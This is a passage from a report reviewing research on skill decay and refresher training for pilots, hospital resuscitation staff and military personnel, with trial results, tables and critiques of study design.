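A laboratory experiment did follow people over time, though they were novices. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 people to keep a simulated aircraft at the right angles of pitch (nose up or down) and roll (wings tilted left or right), a task with no procedure to remember. Different groups had their first retention test after two, three or six months. All had become significantly less accurate, but those who had waited six months were not significantly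 worse than those who had waited two. With about 13 people in a group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests an early drop followed by a slower decline. People lost less control of pitch, which they had mastered sooner, than of roll. Five practice runs of 90 seconds each were enough to restore accuracy after two months, but not after three.

These findings can all be true because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck's team measured every deviation and set the limit at one dot, a smaller distance on the display. A pilot could pass the first test and fail the second. Casner's volunteers may also have been more confident than average, and the study didn't compare them with well-practised pilots, so it could have missed a moderate loss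 of precision that all the volunteers shared. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' control as somewhat rusty. The 2016 study did not test navigation or fault-finding, so it can't show whether control lasts longer than those skills.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 US airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence, although they believed they were still highly skilled. The pilots were not briefed beforehand, so their scores are close to what they would have managed in a real failure. The licence test is stricter than some situations require, since a slightly untidy approach on a clear day may do no harm.

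### What the rules require

US rules let a private pilot go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in conditions where pilots can navigate by sight. The limit for flying on instruments is six months. Casner and colleagues think Mengelkoch's experiment influenced this difference. The FAA also requires private pilots to have a flight review every 24 months.

Airline pilots are checked more often. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reports that US airline pilots must pass a proficiency check every year, and that European pilots need recurrent training and a check every 12 months to keep their qualification for an aircraft type. Neither system specifically requires pilots to practice hand-flying more often than that. Examiners also watch crews on normal flights, but mainly to see whether they follow standard procedures and work well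 together. Airlines can exceed the minimum, and the pilots in Haslbeck's 2014 experiment had four simulator sessions a year. A quarter of the long-haul captains still exceeded the limits, though their last two sessions had focused more on decisions than on steering.

Research supports a shorter limit for instrument flying than for visual flying, since instrument flying relies more on memory and awareness, but it gives less support to the specific limits chosen. Mengelkoch's group found a significant loss of mental skills after four months, two months before the US limit for instrument flight. In the private-pilot study, people with no further training had lost most of what they would lose by the eighth month, so a review at 24 months would come far too late to prevent it. Nobody tested them before eight months, so we don't know whether they needed practice every two months or every six. Pilots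 may at least be able to regain the lost skill quickly. Gawron cites a 1971 study in which private pilots regained their instrument proficiency with 50 minutes of ground instruction and two and a half hours in the air.

There is even less evidence on how often airline pilots need to practice, because the main experiments tested each person only once. Leonidov calculates an interval of about two and a half months, but the calculation relies on an unsupported figure. It uses an exponential forgetting curve and assumes that mental flying skills fall by 30% in four months and that pilots must stay above 80% of their original level. Leonidov credits the 30% to Casner and colleagues, who measured no such decline.

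Regulators have so far preferred advice to new requirements. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) encourages airlines to include hand-flying in training and, where feasible, on normal flights, but does not think the problem serious enough for a mandatory safety directive. It found that airline policies range from using full automation except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA, which was open to extensive hand-flying on normal flights in its 2022 guidance. EASA wants airlines to assess conditions such as weather, traffic and workload first.

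Some pilots avoid hand-flying practice even when it is available. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a survey of just over 20 airlines, in which 30% of respondents admitted knowing little about their own pilots' hand-flying proficiency. All the European airlines said they trained hand-flying both in simulators and on normal flights. Elsewhere, many airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying with passengers aboard. Respondents also said that pilots fear showing up in flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flights, if they fly less precisely than the autopilot. EASA recommends the same monitoring to keep hand-flying safe, so airlines that follow its advice may need to reassure pilots about how they will use the data.

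The survey relied on managers' answers, but Halldale also reports flight data from one airline outside Europe. There, 25% to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after switching off the autopilot during an approach, which suggests poor technique. Earlier records would be needed to tell whether those pilots had lost the skill or never learned it properly. In *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* (The New Indian Express, October 2026), Mohan Ranganathan, a safety consultant and former Boeing instructor, also blamed automation for eroding manual skills, but that is one expert's opinion.

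More hand-flying would probably make pilots' control more precise but do less for their navigation and fault-finding, especially if they practise in quiet conditions with the flight director on and the computer still tracking the route. Casner and colleagues recommend practising those skills separately, perhaps on desktop simulators, or getting pilots to follow the automation more actively. They question how much the second approach can help, because people struggle to concentrate on a system that rarely fails.

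## Resuscitation: how soon skills fade and how often to retrain

Hospital staff can start to lose their resuscitation skills within three months of a course, but many do not retrain for one or two years. In a 2019 trial, people who practised monthly did far better after a year than those who did so every three, six or twelve months. The evidence is weaker on how the longer intervals compare, and nearly all of it comes from tests on manikins.

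Unlike the pilot studies, several resuscitation trials assigned people to practise at different intervals, which makes CPR the best-tested case of refresher timing.

### What a manikin can measure

Rescuers have to press the chest deeply enough and at the right speed, and let it rise fully after each push so that the heart can refill with blood. Researchers call this last step release or recoil. For adults, the usual targets are 50 to 60 millimetres deep and 100 to 120 compressions a minute. Some tests also cover hand position and ventilations, the breaths a rescuer gives with a bag and mask.

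Sensors in a training manikin can record every compression. Instructors can't do this reliably by eye, according to the American Heart Association's guideline on resuscitation training, *Part 12* (2025). A sensor test takes about two minutes and tests everyone on the same simulated patient. The targets also give researchers a pass standard, which an effect size lacks. Volunteers are fairly easy to find because hospitals employ many people who need the skill.

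Researchers can score the recordings by requiring nearly every compression to meet all three targets or by combining several measures into one score. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, used a combined score from 0 to 100 that drew on average depth and rate, with a pass mark of 75. A rescuer who presses too lightly half the time and too hard the other half could have a good average depth but very few compressions at the right depth.

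### Skills at three to nine months

The American Heart Association says resuscitation skills can start to fade as early as three months after a basic course. Many other studies retested people at about six months and found that they had kept part of what they learned.

*Helping Babies Breathe (HBB) training* followed doctors and nurses who had learned to resuscitate newborn babies. Right after the course, 99% passed a practical test. On average six to seven months later, 81% passed, and a refresher brought the figure back to 99%. Those who failed had not waited significantly longer since the course than those who passed, so small differences in waiting time did not explain who failed.

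Skill loss can be concentrated in the parts that matter most. In *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge*, children's nurses were still better at most steps six months after the course than before it, but not at the depth and rate of their compressions.

Knowledge may fade more than physical skill. *Nursing training and retraining on cardiopulmonary resuscitation* followed 56 nursing staff for 18 months. After the first course, their scores fell by 18.2% on a written test and 7.6% on a practical one. After they retrained at nine months, the losses were smaller, at 13.0% and 5.3%. The two tests had different content, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. *Assessment of nurses’ cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge and skills within three district hospitals* found that nurses in Botswana also lost knowledge and skill within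 six months.

A certificate in basic life support is commonly valid for two years, and much of the skill can fade before it expires. The 475 American nursing students in the trial by Oermann and colleagues all held a certificate. On their first test, before any new practice, the four groups' average scores ranged from 55 to 62 for compressions, where the pass mark was 75, and from 16 to 23 for ventilations. Their hand position and release were almost perfect, but fewer than half of their compressions were at the right rate.

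Some of these students may never have learned to ventilate properly, rather than having forgotten how. The study of children's nurses suggests the same problem. Two-thirds of the nurses had taken CPR training in the six months before the study, yet their knowledge and skills were very poor when it began. Requiring people to recertify more often would do little for those whose first course did not teach them the skill.

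### Monthly practice against longer intervals

*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned nurses to practise CPR every one, three, six or twelve months for a year. In each session, they did two minutes of CPR on a manikin while a screen showed their performance and a coach gave advice. They repeated this until they achieved "excellent CPR" or had made three attempts.

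The standard for excellence required at least 90% of compressions over the two minutes to be at the right depth and rate, with complete release. The groups performed about equally well at the start. The researchers tested everyone after 12 months, and the analysis covered 167 people. The session counts and minutes in the table follow from the intervals and the limit of three attempts.

| Practice interval | Sessions a year | Maximum practice a year | Excellent CPR at 12 months | p-value compared with monthly |
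|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 72 minutes | 58% | – |
| 3 months | 4 | 24 minutes | 26% | 0.008 |
| 6 months | 2 | 12 minutes | 21% | 0.002 |
| 12 months | 1 | 6 minutes | 15% | below 0.001 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the advantage of monthly practice, but it could easily explain the differences among the other three groups. With about 42 people in each group, even the 11-point gap between practising every three months and practising once a year is not statistically significant. The percentages fall in the expected order, but the trial can't establish that quarterly practice is better than yearly.

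The monthly group also had three times as much practice as the quarterly group and twelve times as much as the yearly group. It had probably practised more recently, too. If each group took the final test when its next session was due, the monthly group had last practised one month earlier and the yearly group a year earlier. The benefit could have come from the spacing of the sessions, the total amount of practice, or the shorter gap before the test.

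A hospital choosing among these four programmes doesn't need to tell the three explanations apart, because its staff would get all the benefits of monthly practice together. The distinction matters to a hospital that can give each person only four sessions and wants to know when to hold them.

The trial by Oermann and colleagues comes closer to answering that question, because every student had four sessions. Depending on their group, students had them on consecutive days, weekly, monthly or quarterly. Each session began with a test without feedback, so the fourth test showed what students could do after three rounds of practice. The table gives their average scores.

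| Interval between sessions | Compressions, first test | Compressions, fourth test | Ventilations, first test | Ventilations, fourth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 62 | 90 | 18 | 88 |
| 1 week | 55 | 88 | 16 | 85 |
| 1 month | 55 | 83 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 months | 60 | 81 | 23 | 68 |

For compressions, the only significant difference on the fourth test was between daily and quarterly practice. The monthly and quarterly groups had the same number of sessions and scored less than three points apart, which suggests that much of the benefit of monthly practice in the 2019 trial came from the additional practice. But an average score can hide differences that a strict standard would reveal. Students in the quarterly group were still below the pass mark for ventilations, so the best interval may depend on the skill.

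The scores don't show that daily practice is the best way to keep a skill. Students in the daily group took their fourth test one day after practising, while those in the quarterly group took it three months after practising. Nobody tested all four groups after the same long gap. Research on spacing generally finds that people remember a skill for longer when they spread out their practice, so the daily group could have forgotten the skill fastest, even if they also learned it fastest.

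A third randomised trial supports short monthly sessions. In *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance*, students who practised for six minutes a month maintained or improved their skills over a year. Students without this practice gave ventilations that were too small throughout the year, and they became significantly worse at pressing deeply enough between the ninth and twelfth months.

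Monthly sessions of up to six minutes add up to at most 144 minutes over two years, less than the shorter of the two courses at the Norwegian hospitals that Hopstock surveyed. That total excludes the time staff need to leave their patients and reach a manikin. Attendance may also be hard to maintain, since the American Heart Association notes that it fell in the 2019 trial as sessions became more frequent. If the less committed nurses dropped out of monthly practice, 58% would be too high an estimate for a hospital's whole staff.

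### Three months or six?

In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) report a Brazilian trial that randomly assigned fifth- and sixth-year medical students to practise every three months or every six. At six months, the median overall score was 98% in both groups. The researchers suggest that practice every six months may be enough.

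This partly agrees with the 2019 trial, in which Anderson and colleagues also found similar results for three and six months, at 26% and 21%. They found a large advantage only for monthly practice, which the Brazilian researchers did not test. The two studies differ mainly in how well people performed at either interval. Nearly all the Brazilian students seemed excellent after six months, while most of the nurses on the same schedule fell short of that standard after a year.

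Much of that disagreement comes from the scoring. The Brazilian students had a median overall score of 98%, but the median share of compressions at the right depth was only about 77%. At least half of these students would have failed under the 2019 standard, which required 90%. Both groups were also so close to the maximum overall score that an extra session could hardly have raised it.

The Brazilian researchers also used each student's best result from up to three attempts with the feedback device. On the first day, students had a median score of 60% without the device and 95% once they used it, though some of that rise may reflect the extra repetition. Because students used the device in the later tests too, those tests measured both how much they remembered and how well they could follow live feedback. This is a reasonable test for a hospital that uses such devices on patients, as this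 one does, but only three of the 43 students had ever used one in a real resuscitation.

The students also practised outside the trial. All had trained in basic life support before it started, and in the six months before the trial the typical student had performed CPR two or three times on real patients and three times in simulations. Many were therefore already practising about once a month, whichever group they joined. Most ward nurses get much less practice than this.

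The trial was also small. Of the 62 students who agreed to take part, 43 took the six-month test, and the researchers had planned to recruit only enough people to detect a large difference. A trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 26% against 21%. By six months, one group had also had only one more session than the other. The result is consistent with three-monthly practice being useless, slightly helpful or moderately helpful.

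The results of one refresher were less encouraging in a Chinese study of new nurses. In *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave 148 nurses about two hours of hands-on training, and half of them had another session after three months. At six months, the median depth of chest compressions was 52 millimetres for nurses who had the refresher and 47.5 millimetres, below the target, for those who hadn't. The median skill score had fallen by 1.2 points since the first course in the refresher group and by 7.8 in the other group.

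But a statistical analysis of the two groups over time found no significant benefit for overall skill, and the researchers concluded that the refresher had not improved retention. The raw scores are hard to interpret because the nurses without a refresher had scored higher immediately after the first course, which left more room for their scores to drop. The researchers also assigned two clusters of hospital sites, rather than individual nurses, to the schedules, so any difference between the sites could look like an effect of the refresher.

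Neither group was ready for a cardiac arrest at six months by the study's own standard. The pass mark was 60 points out of 74, and the median score was 57.7 with the refresher and 54.6 without. Written test scores had returned to about their pre-training level. One more session could not maintain a standard that most of these nurses had never reached. Even right after the first course, the typical nurse in each group got fewer than half of the compressions to the right depth.

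*Effectiveness of Blended Versus Traditional Refresher Training for Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2024) compared refreshers every six and twelve months among 1,163 adults in Taiwan, recruited mainly through workplaces and public bodies. Skills declined in all groups over two years, but significantly more in the group with yearly refreshers. Self-study with an 18-minute online lesson worked about as well as instructor-led sessions. The study did not assign people at random, and the groups differed in age, education and previous training. It tested everyone just before a refresher, so people on the six-month schedule had gone half as long since their last training as the others. As in the 2019 trial, the results don't separate the effect of frequent practice from the effect of recent practice.

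The Taiwanese results also show that a group's average can be a poor guide to its members' readiness. Right after the first course, every group's average depth, rate and release met the standard for high-quality CPR, but no more than 32% of the individuals in any group met it.

### What the resuscitation councils recommend

The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) reviews the evidence on which national councils base their guidelines. It did not review spaced training for its 2025 recommendations. *Education, Implementation, and Teams* (Greif, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the committee's chapter on training, lists the subject among the topics left out. The latest recommendation on spaced training in ILCOR's *Prior Treatment Recommendation and 2021 to 2025 Treatment Recommendations* dates from 2020. It suggests that courses may spread training or retraining over time instead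 of providing it all at once, which ILCOR calls a weak recommendation based on evidence of very low certainty.

In 2025 the American Heart Association went further and gave its strongest class of recommendation to booster sessions, which are short refreshers after a conventional course. It rated the evidence as moderate and cited seven randomised trials that compared boosters every one to six months with no boosters. In one trial, staff who had 15-minute boosters every two, three or six months were quicker to start compressions and to use a defibrillator. This trial is useful evidence on procedural skill because most of the others measured only how well people gave compressions or ventilated once they had begun.

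The association was more cautious about replacing a conventional course with a series of shorter sessions, calling the change reasonable. In one trial, ambulance staff learned to resuscitate children either in four weekly sessions or on two consecutive days. Three months later, the weekly group was better at ventilating infants and at inserting a needle into bone to give drugs. The groups did not differ significantly in chest compressions.

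ILCOR and the American Heart Association gave different ratings partly because they addressed different questions, and partly because they had to judge how much weight to give manikin results. The association explains that the usual method for grading medical evidence gives no specific guidance on outcomes such as performance in a simulation, so its experts also considered how important a skill seemed and what improving it might mean for patients. ILCOR lists data on real resuscitations and survival as major gaps in the evidence on spaced training.

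European advice is similar but less specific. A public draft by Nabecker, de Raad and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025*, recommends several short sessions spread over time, and Resuscitation Council UK's *Education Guidelines* also favour spaced learning. The main recommendations in both give no interval, and neither does the American recommendation on boosters. However, Huang and colleagues report that the American Heart Association's practice programme calls for sessions at least every three months.

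Retraining every three months is a defensible compromise, but the trials don't show that it is the best interval. In the trial by Oermann and colleagues, students who practiced quarterly reached an average compression score of 81, above the pass mark. In the 2019 trial, only about a quarter of the people on that schedule met the stricter standard. A hospital that wants most of its staff to meet that standard would need closer to monthly practice. To decide whether that is worth the effort, it would need to know how many more patients would survive.

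### From manikins to patients

No trial has answered that question, and one would have to be very large. Researchers would need to follow about 1,800 cardiac arrests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 15% to 20% due to more frequent practice. At the Norwegian rate of 54 resuscitation attempts a year per 1,000 beds outside critical care, that would take a year of arrests from hospitals with more than 33,000 such beds. The trial would probably have to be even larger, because researchers would have to assign whole wards or hospitals to each practice schedule. Only 16 of the 355 students who told Oermann and colleagues about their experience performed CPR in a real arrest during the study.

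Researchers measure manikin performance instead because good compressions are associated with better survival. Practice that improves compressions will probably help patients, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Someone practising on a manikin knows that the test is about to start and that the patient needs CPR, whereas on a ward someone must first recognise the arrest, call for help and clear space to work. Oermann and colleagues designed their sessions to cover compressions and ventilations as separate skills, not the whole sequence.

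The same uncertainty affects better-studied parts of resuscitation training. In 2025 ILCOR strongly recommended that trainees use devices that give live feedback on their compressions. Across the 15 randomised trials in its review, with 4,185 participants, people who trained with feedback pressed deeper by an average of 0.76 standard deviations, though results varied widely between trials. Greif and colleagues found no study of whether this training improved survival or the quality of CPR on real patients, and they list its effect on skill retention after the course as an open question.

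Some direct evidence comes from newborn care. The American Heart Association cites an observational study in which staff began practising newborn resuscitation for three to five minutes every week. Their care of real babies improved and fewer infants died. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to practise, so other changes at the same time could have contributed. The result may not carry over to adults, because newborns in trouble usually need help with breathing more than chest compressions. ILCOR describes the data on infant deaths in the first 24 hours as limited and found none on whether babies survived to leave hospital.

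Studies of advanced life support courses, which cover drugs and other treatments as well as basic CPR, do measure outcomes for patients. ILCOR strongly recommends these courses for staff who provide advanced life support, although it considers the evidence very uncertain. Greif and colleagues explain that the committee placed great value on the possibility that the courses save lives, given that they do little harm. ILCOR adds that nobody knows how often staff must retrain to sustain any benefit to patients.

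The Australian study of paramedics also linked practice to survival, but that practice came from real cases. Greif and colleagues repeat ILCOR's 2020 suggestion that ambulance services monitor how many arrests their staff attend and make sure each team includes someone with recent experience. This too is a weak recommendation based on evidence of very low certainty. Huang and colleagues found that nurses who had performed compressions on a real patient retained their skills better, but only 11 nurses had done so. Researchers have not shown that practice on a manikin can fully replace that experience.

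## Military readiness: predicting decay for each task and for whole teams

The US Army can predict fairly well which tasks soldiers will forget first, using a ten-question form. It is harder to predict how many soldiers will still be able to do a task months later, because the soldiers in the Army's tests kept practising between retests. There is much less evidence about teams, and the most detailed experiment used students playing a computer game.

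### Many tasks and no date for the next war

An armed force can't test its members every few months on everything they might have to do in a war, the way a hospital can test its staff on CPR. *Measuring Learning Transfer and Decay From Initial Skill Training* (Sayala, Carey and Stoloff, 2010) looked for skills that new sailors were likely to lose. The US Navy's official lists for just three kinds of technician contained 350, 603 and 662 skills. Panels of experts cut these to 99 by keeping only the skills that sailors learned in their first courses and needed within two years.

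Commanders also don't know when the next war will start, so they can't schedule refreshers for the month before. Retraining too early takes up time with things soldiers still remember, but if they wait too long, they may have to relearn the task from the beginning. Active service doesn't always provide practice either. *Examining Operational Skill Decay* (Holt, Schreiber and colleagues, 2011) notes that fighter pilots on deployment may fly many uneventful patrols and rarely use their combat skills.

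In the early 1980s the US Army Research Institute commissioned a method for ranking tasks without testing anyone. Until then, trainers had relied on their "best guess" about what to retrain and when, according to *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985).

### How the Army scores a task

A trainer answers up to ten questions about a task, and each answer earns points. A high total means soldiers should remember the task well. Trainers rate the task as the Army tests it, not as soldiers would do it in combat.

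The table applies the form to boresighting, in which a soldier uses a distant object to line up a howitzer's telescope with its barrel. The answers are illustrative, but they fit the task description in *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985), and their total reproduces the forecast given there.

| Question | Possible points | Answer for boresighting | Points |
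|---|---|---|---|
| Do soldiers use a job or memory aid? | 0 to 1 | No | 0 |
| How good is the aid? | 1 to 56 | Skipped | – |
| How many steps are there? | 0 (over ten) to 25 (one) | Eight | 12 |
| Do the steps have a fixed order? | 0 to 10 | All of them | 5 |
| Can soldiers tell from the task itself whether they are doing it correctly? | 0 to 22 | No | 0 |
| Is there a time limit? | 0 (hard to meet) to 40 (none) | Yes, fairly easy to meet | 35 |
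| How much thinking does it take? | 0 to 37 | Simple thinking | 28 |
| How many facts must soldiers memorise? | 0 to 20 | One to three | 18 |
| How hard are the facts to remember? | 0 to 34 | Somewhat hard | 12 |
| How much fine motor skill does it take? | 0 to 16 | None | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **112** |

The trainer then converts the total into a forecast:

percentage still able to do the task = 100 × ((total − 80) ÷ 100)^(weeks ÷ 8)

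After eight weeks the exponent is 1, so the forecast for boresighting is 112 − 80, or 32%. The forecast falls exponentially, to 10% after 16 weeks and 3% after 24 weeks. The formula assumes that every soldier could do the task at the start and has not practised since.

The researchers set the points using 54 infantry and basic-training tasks on which soldiers had been retested after about two months. They calculated which answers best predicted the share of soldiers who passed. The ratings accounted for 79% of the variation between tasks, but some of the points are based on little or no data. For example, none of the 54 tasks had an excellent memory aid, so the researchers used their judgement to give that answer 56 points.

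Those 56 points make a large difference to the forecast. An excellent aid would also supply the facts that soldiers otherwise have to memorise, and trainers would skip the questions about steps. Boresighting would then score 176 points, raising the 24-week forecast from 3% to 88%.

An earlier part of the same project gives some support for such a large effect. Vehicle mechanics who worked from technical manuals made less than one error per task on average after about two months, although they had become slower. But an aid helps only if soldiers use it. When artillery crews were first tested on the howitzer's breech, the mechanism that closes the rear of the barrel, only 21% opened the manual at the right section. The researchers found it almost impossible to prop the manual open where a soldier could read it while working with both hands.

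### How the forecasts compared with retests

In the main test of the method, about 140 artillery soldiers trained on 22 tasks and took retests over the next six months. The table shows the average forecast and result across all the tasks, and the figures for boresighting.

| Months after training | Average forecast | Average result | Correlation across tasks | Boresighting forecast | Boresighting result |
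|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 75% | 0.91 | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 53% | 60% | 0.61 | 10% | 21% |
| 6 | 41% | 79% | 0.71 | 3% | 45% |

The form was good at ranking tasks. Four of the five tasks with the lowest forecasts were among the five that soldiers did worst after two months. Three of them were among the worst five after four months, and three after six months. A trainer with time to refresh only a few tasks would have chosen much better with the form than at random.

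The forecasts of how many soldiers would pass were close at two months but far too low at six. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the method was at fault, because many soldiers had practiced between tests. About half reported individual training on the tasks before the first retest, about 70% between the first and second, and about 45% between the second and third. Some had also taken earlier retests. But practice doesn't fully explain the results, because soldiers did worst on the second retest, at four months, just after reporting the most training.

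Rose and colleagues call this a "true" test because they had not used the artillery tasks to set the points, but the correlations may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. They had used the artillery results to choose between several dozen forgetting formulas, and they added the question about time limits after finding that their forecasts for timed artillery tasks were too high.

A simpler predictor worked about as well. The share of soldiers who passed a task on their first attempt, before any training in the study, correlated with the later results at 0.80, 0.64 and 0.75. Rose and colleagues thought this measure added too little to the form to justify testing large groups of soldiers. An organisation that already records first-attempt results could use them to decide which tasks to refresh.

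Task difficulty mattered more than the other factors the researchers examined. Each soldier did extra repetitions of half the tasks after getting them right, a form of overlearning. This helped a little at two months, but the benefit had disappeared by four. Earlier Army research had found that extra training improved retention, so the soldiers in this study may have had too little of it. Soldiers with higher scores on the Army's aptitude test for artillery tended to work slightly faster, but the relationship was weak.

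None of these methods can show which soldiers need a refresher. The form's forecast is for a whole unit, whereas newer models try to set a refresher date for each person.

### The steps that soldiers forget

A soldier can fail a task by getting one step wrong. After two months, soldiers setting the angle of the cannon performed about 91% of the steps correctly, but only 59% of the soldiers passed the task. Averaging the scores for each step would have made the unit look much readier than it was.

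Many of the mistakes involved steps that seemed arbitrary. In boresighting, soldiers consistently forgot or miscalculated a small correction that this type of howitzer needs. When reassembling a machine gun, they often put the cover group back incorrectly, because nothing on the gun showed which side the hinge pin went on. Some soldiers had also memorised a procedure without understanding it. When checking an instrument that measures the angle of the barrel, many used the wrong settings and then reported that the instrument was faulty.

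*Task-Element and Individual Differences in Procedural Learning and Retention* (Sticha and Knerr, 1984) lists features that made steps harder to remember in earlier Army studies. Soldiers were more likely to forget a step if neither the previous step nor the equipment reminded them of it, or if they could not see its purpose. This agrees with Prophet's view that people remember well-organised procedures better. The steps without such reminders often included safety precautions, which is worrying because a task can appear to go well even when someone has skipped a safety check.

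Sticha and Knerr also fitted models of learning and forgetting to eight tank-crew tasks, which soldiers repeated a month after training. Allowing for differences between steps improved the models more than allowing for differences in soldiers' aptitude. For these tasks, at least, finding the weak steps may be more useful than finding soldiers with low aptitude scores.

In their models, forgetting slows down over time, whereas in the Army's formula the share of capable soldiers falls at a constant proportional rate. Some evidence from working tank crews supports the idea that forgetting slows. Sticha and Knerr describe an earlier analysis of crews tested at least three months after training, in which performance did not depend on how much time had passed. Most of the forgetting may already have happened by then, though the crews' regular work could also have maintained some of their skills.

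### Why F-16 pilots showed little decay

Holt and colleagues gave teams of four F-16 pilots a week of simulated air combat. Eighteen teams completed the study, 11 returning for a retest after three months and seven after six. On their first day back, the teams did not do significantly worse on any measure of how a mission turned out, such as the number of enemy strike aircraft they stopped.

The results for keeping a safe distance from enemy aircraft were stranger. Measured by how long enemy aircraft spent dangerously close, teams retested after three months did 42% worse than at the end of training, but teams retested after six months did 52% better. Four related measures showed the same pattern. Forgetting can't explain why the teams with the longer gap improved.

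Holt and colleagues "strongly suspect" that the pilots did lose skill and that the study failed to detect it. They distinguish pure decay, which occurs without any practice, from residual decay, which remains after normal work and training. The study could measure only residual decay because the pilots continued their normal duties. The pilots were also experienced, averaging 930 hours in the F-16, and some may have prepared for the second visit. Nearly every simulated mission succeeded by the end of the first week, so pilots who were better than the missions required could have lost some skill without failing more often.

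These explanations are plausible, but the study can't confirm them, because no pilot completed all the weekly activity records that the researchers had asked them to enter on a website. Holt and colleagues also argue that the small losses they saw on many measures would have been statistically significant in a larger study. That assumes additional teams would have shown the same losses, which a larger study would need to test.

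The result may still be useful to a squadron commander, who needs to know how well pilots perform after months of normal duty. It suggests that experienced pilots who keep flying and training can retain much of what they gain from a week in the simulator. But it can't be applied to long, uneventful deployments, the problem that prompted the research.

### Individual and team practice

Members of a team can forget how to do their own jobs, and they can also get worse at working together. Arthur and colleagues searched for research on skill decay published since 2012 and found 67 papers on individuals and only three on teams.

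In their own oil-rig experiment, described earlier, teams lost far less over the ten-week gap if each member had played a mission alone right before the team mission. One student on each team directed the rig workers, another the helicopters and a third the boats, while a solo player controlled all of them. The table shows how far team and solo scores fell from the end of training to the first mission of each kind after the gap.

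| First mission after the gap | Fall in team score | Fall in solo score |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 35 points | 54 points |
| Team | 93 points | 54 points |

Playing as a team first made no difference to how well students later played alone. Arthur and colleagues explain that a solo player has to practise every role, whereas a student on a team mission practises only one.

The difference between the teams was 58 points, or about 1.1 standard deviations. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.3 to 1.8, so the true benefit could be modest or very large. Arthur and colleagues did not set out to test this effect and say other researchers need to replicate it.

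The experiment also can't show that solo practice is the best preparation for teamwork. It compared teams that had a warm-up with teams that had none, and no team warmed up with only a team mission. A short team mission might have helped just as much. The solo mission came after the ten-week gap, immediately before the team mission, so it helped the students recover their skills. The experiment provides no evidence that occasional solo practice during the gap would have kept those skills from fading.

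### From student teams to real units

Unlike members of a real unit, the students had no contact with their teammates outside the laboratory. One person could also play the whole game, whereas real jobs often need more than one person. For teams whose jobs can't be done alone, Arthur and colleagues suggest that members could practise parts of the task, or learn enough about one another's roles to understand what each person needs.

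Individual practice may also fail to fix problems with coordination. Arthur and colleagues describe experiments by Cooke and others in which three-person crews controlled a simulated drone. The crews had become worse at coordinating after ten weeks or less, although they recovered quickly. Differences in how the members interacted explained more of the loss in team performance than differences in individual skill did. Arthur and colleagues did not measure coordination, and they would not expect solo practice to improve it much.

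In another team experiment, individuals and teams lost hardly any skill after eight weeks without practice on a military command simulation. Individuals declined by 0.11 standard deviations and teams by 0.12. Teams therefore don't necessarily forget more than individuals, and how much they lose probably depends heavily on the task.

A short individual warm-up before a team drill may make the drill more productive, but it would spoil a drill meant to test the team's readiness for a sudden emergency.

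Real units also change members more often than the groups in these studies did. Holt and colleagues allowed no substitutes, and seven of the 27 teams that signed up could not return for the retest. For the artillery study, Rose and colleagues chose soldiers whom the Army was keeping together throughout their first tour of duty, because they were easier to follow. A crew that has just replaced two members could perform worse than either study suggests, even if nobody has forgotten anything.

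### Why field evidence is scarce

To measure decay in a working unit, researchers need people to stop practising, stay in the same team and return for a test they haven't prepared for. Commanders have good reasons to keep their soldiers practising, and can rarely promise to keep a team together. Even a cooperative unit can distort the results. In the infantry part of the Army's project, soldiers did much better after six months than after two or four, and the researchers left the six-month results out of their detailed analysis because of how the unit had affected the tests. Holt and colleagues recommend making activity records compulsory, so that researchers can at least estimate how long each skill went unused.

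Some organisations rely on expert opinion when they have no retests. Sayala and colleagues adapted the Army's questions for the Navy and compared the scores with experts' predictions of which skills would fade within six months. The scores and predictions agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, but the same experts had supplied both the answers and the predictions. The Navy had yet to test whether sailors lost the skills.

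Army leaders consistently said that skills with the computer systems they use to send orders and track vehicles faded quickly without frequent use. *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills* (Goodwin, 2006), a review of research on these systems, found little data to support this belief, and one earlier Army report had questioned it. Most of the digital training that the Army prescribed was for groups, but far less research covered groups than individuals. Software updates also kept adding, removing and moving buttons and menus, so soldiers could arrive at their units trained on an outdated version.

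## Refresher schedules and what can replace them

If people lose skill steadily at the average rate, a refresher about every three months will keep them from losing more than a quarter of what they gained in training. If most of the loss comes early, three months is far too long to wait, so an organisation should test its own staff before relying on the figure. Spreading sessions out makes a skill last longer. Extra practice at the start also helps, though the benefit seems to last for weeks rather than years. Checklists and automatic safeguards can reduce how much people have to remember, but a checklist can't help until someone recognises the problem.

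### Setting an interval

Practice raises performance, which then declines until people practise again. To schedule refreshers, an organisation sets the lowest performance it will accept, estimates how long people take to decline to that level, and holds the next session before then.

The estimate from *Procedural skill retention and decay* that people lose half their gain in accuracy in 6.5 months gives a rough starting point. If the loss follows a straight line from the end of training, they lose a quarter in half that time:

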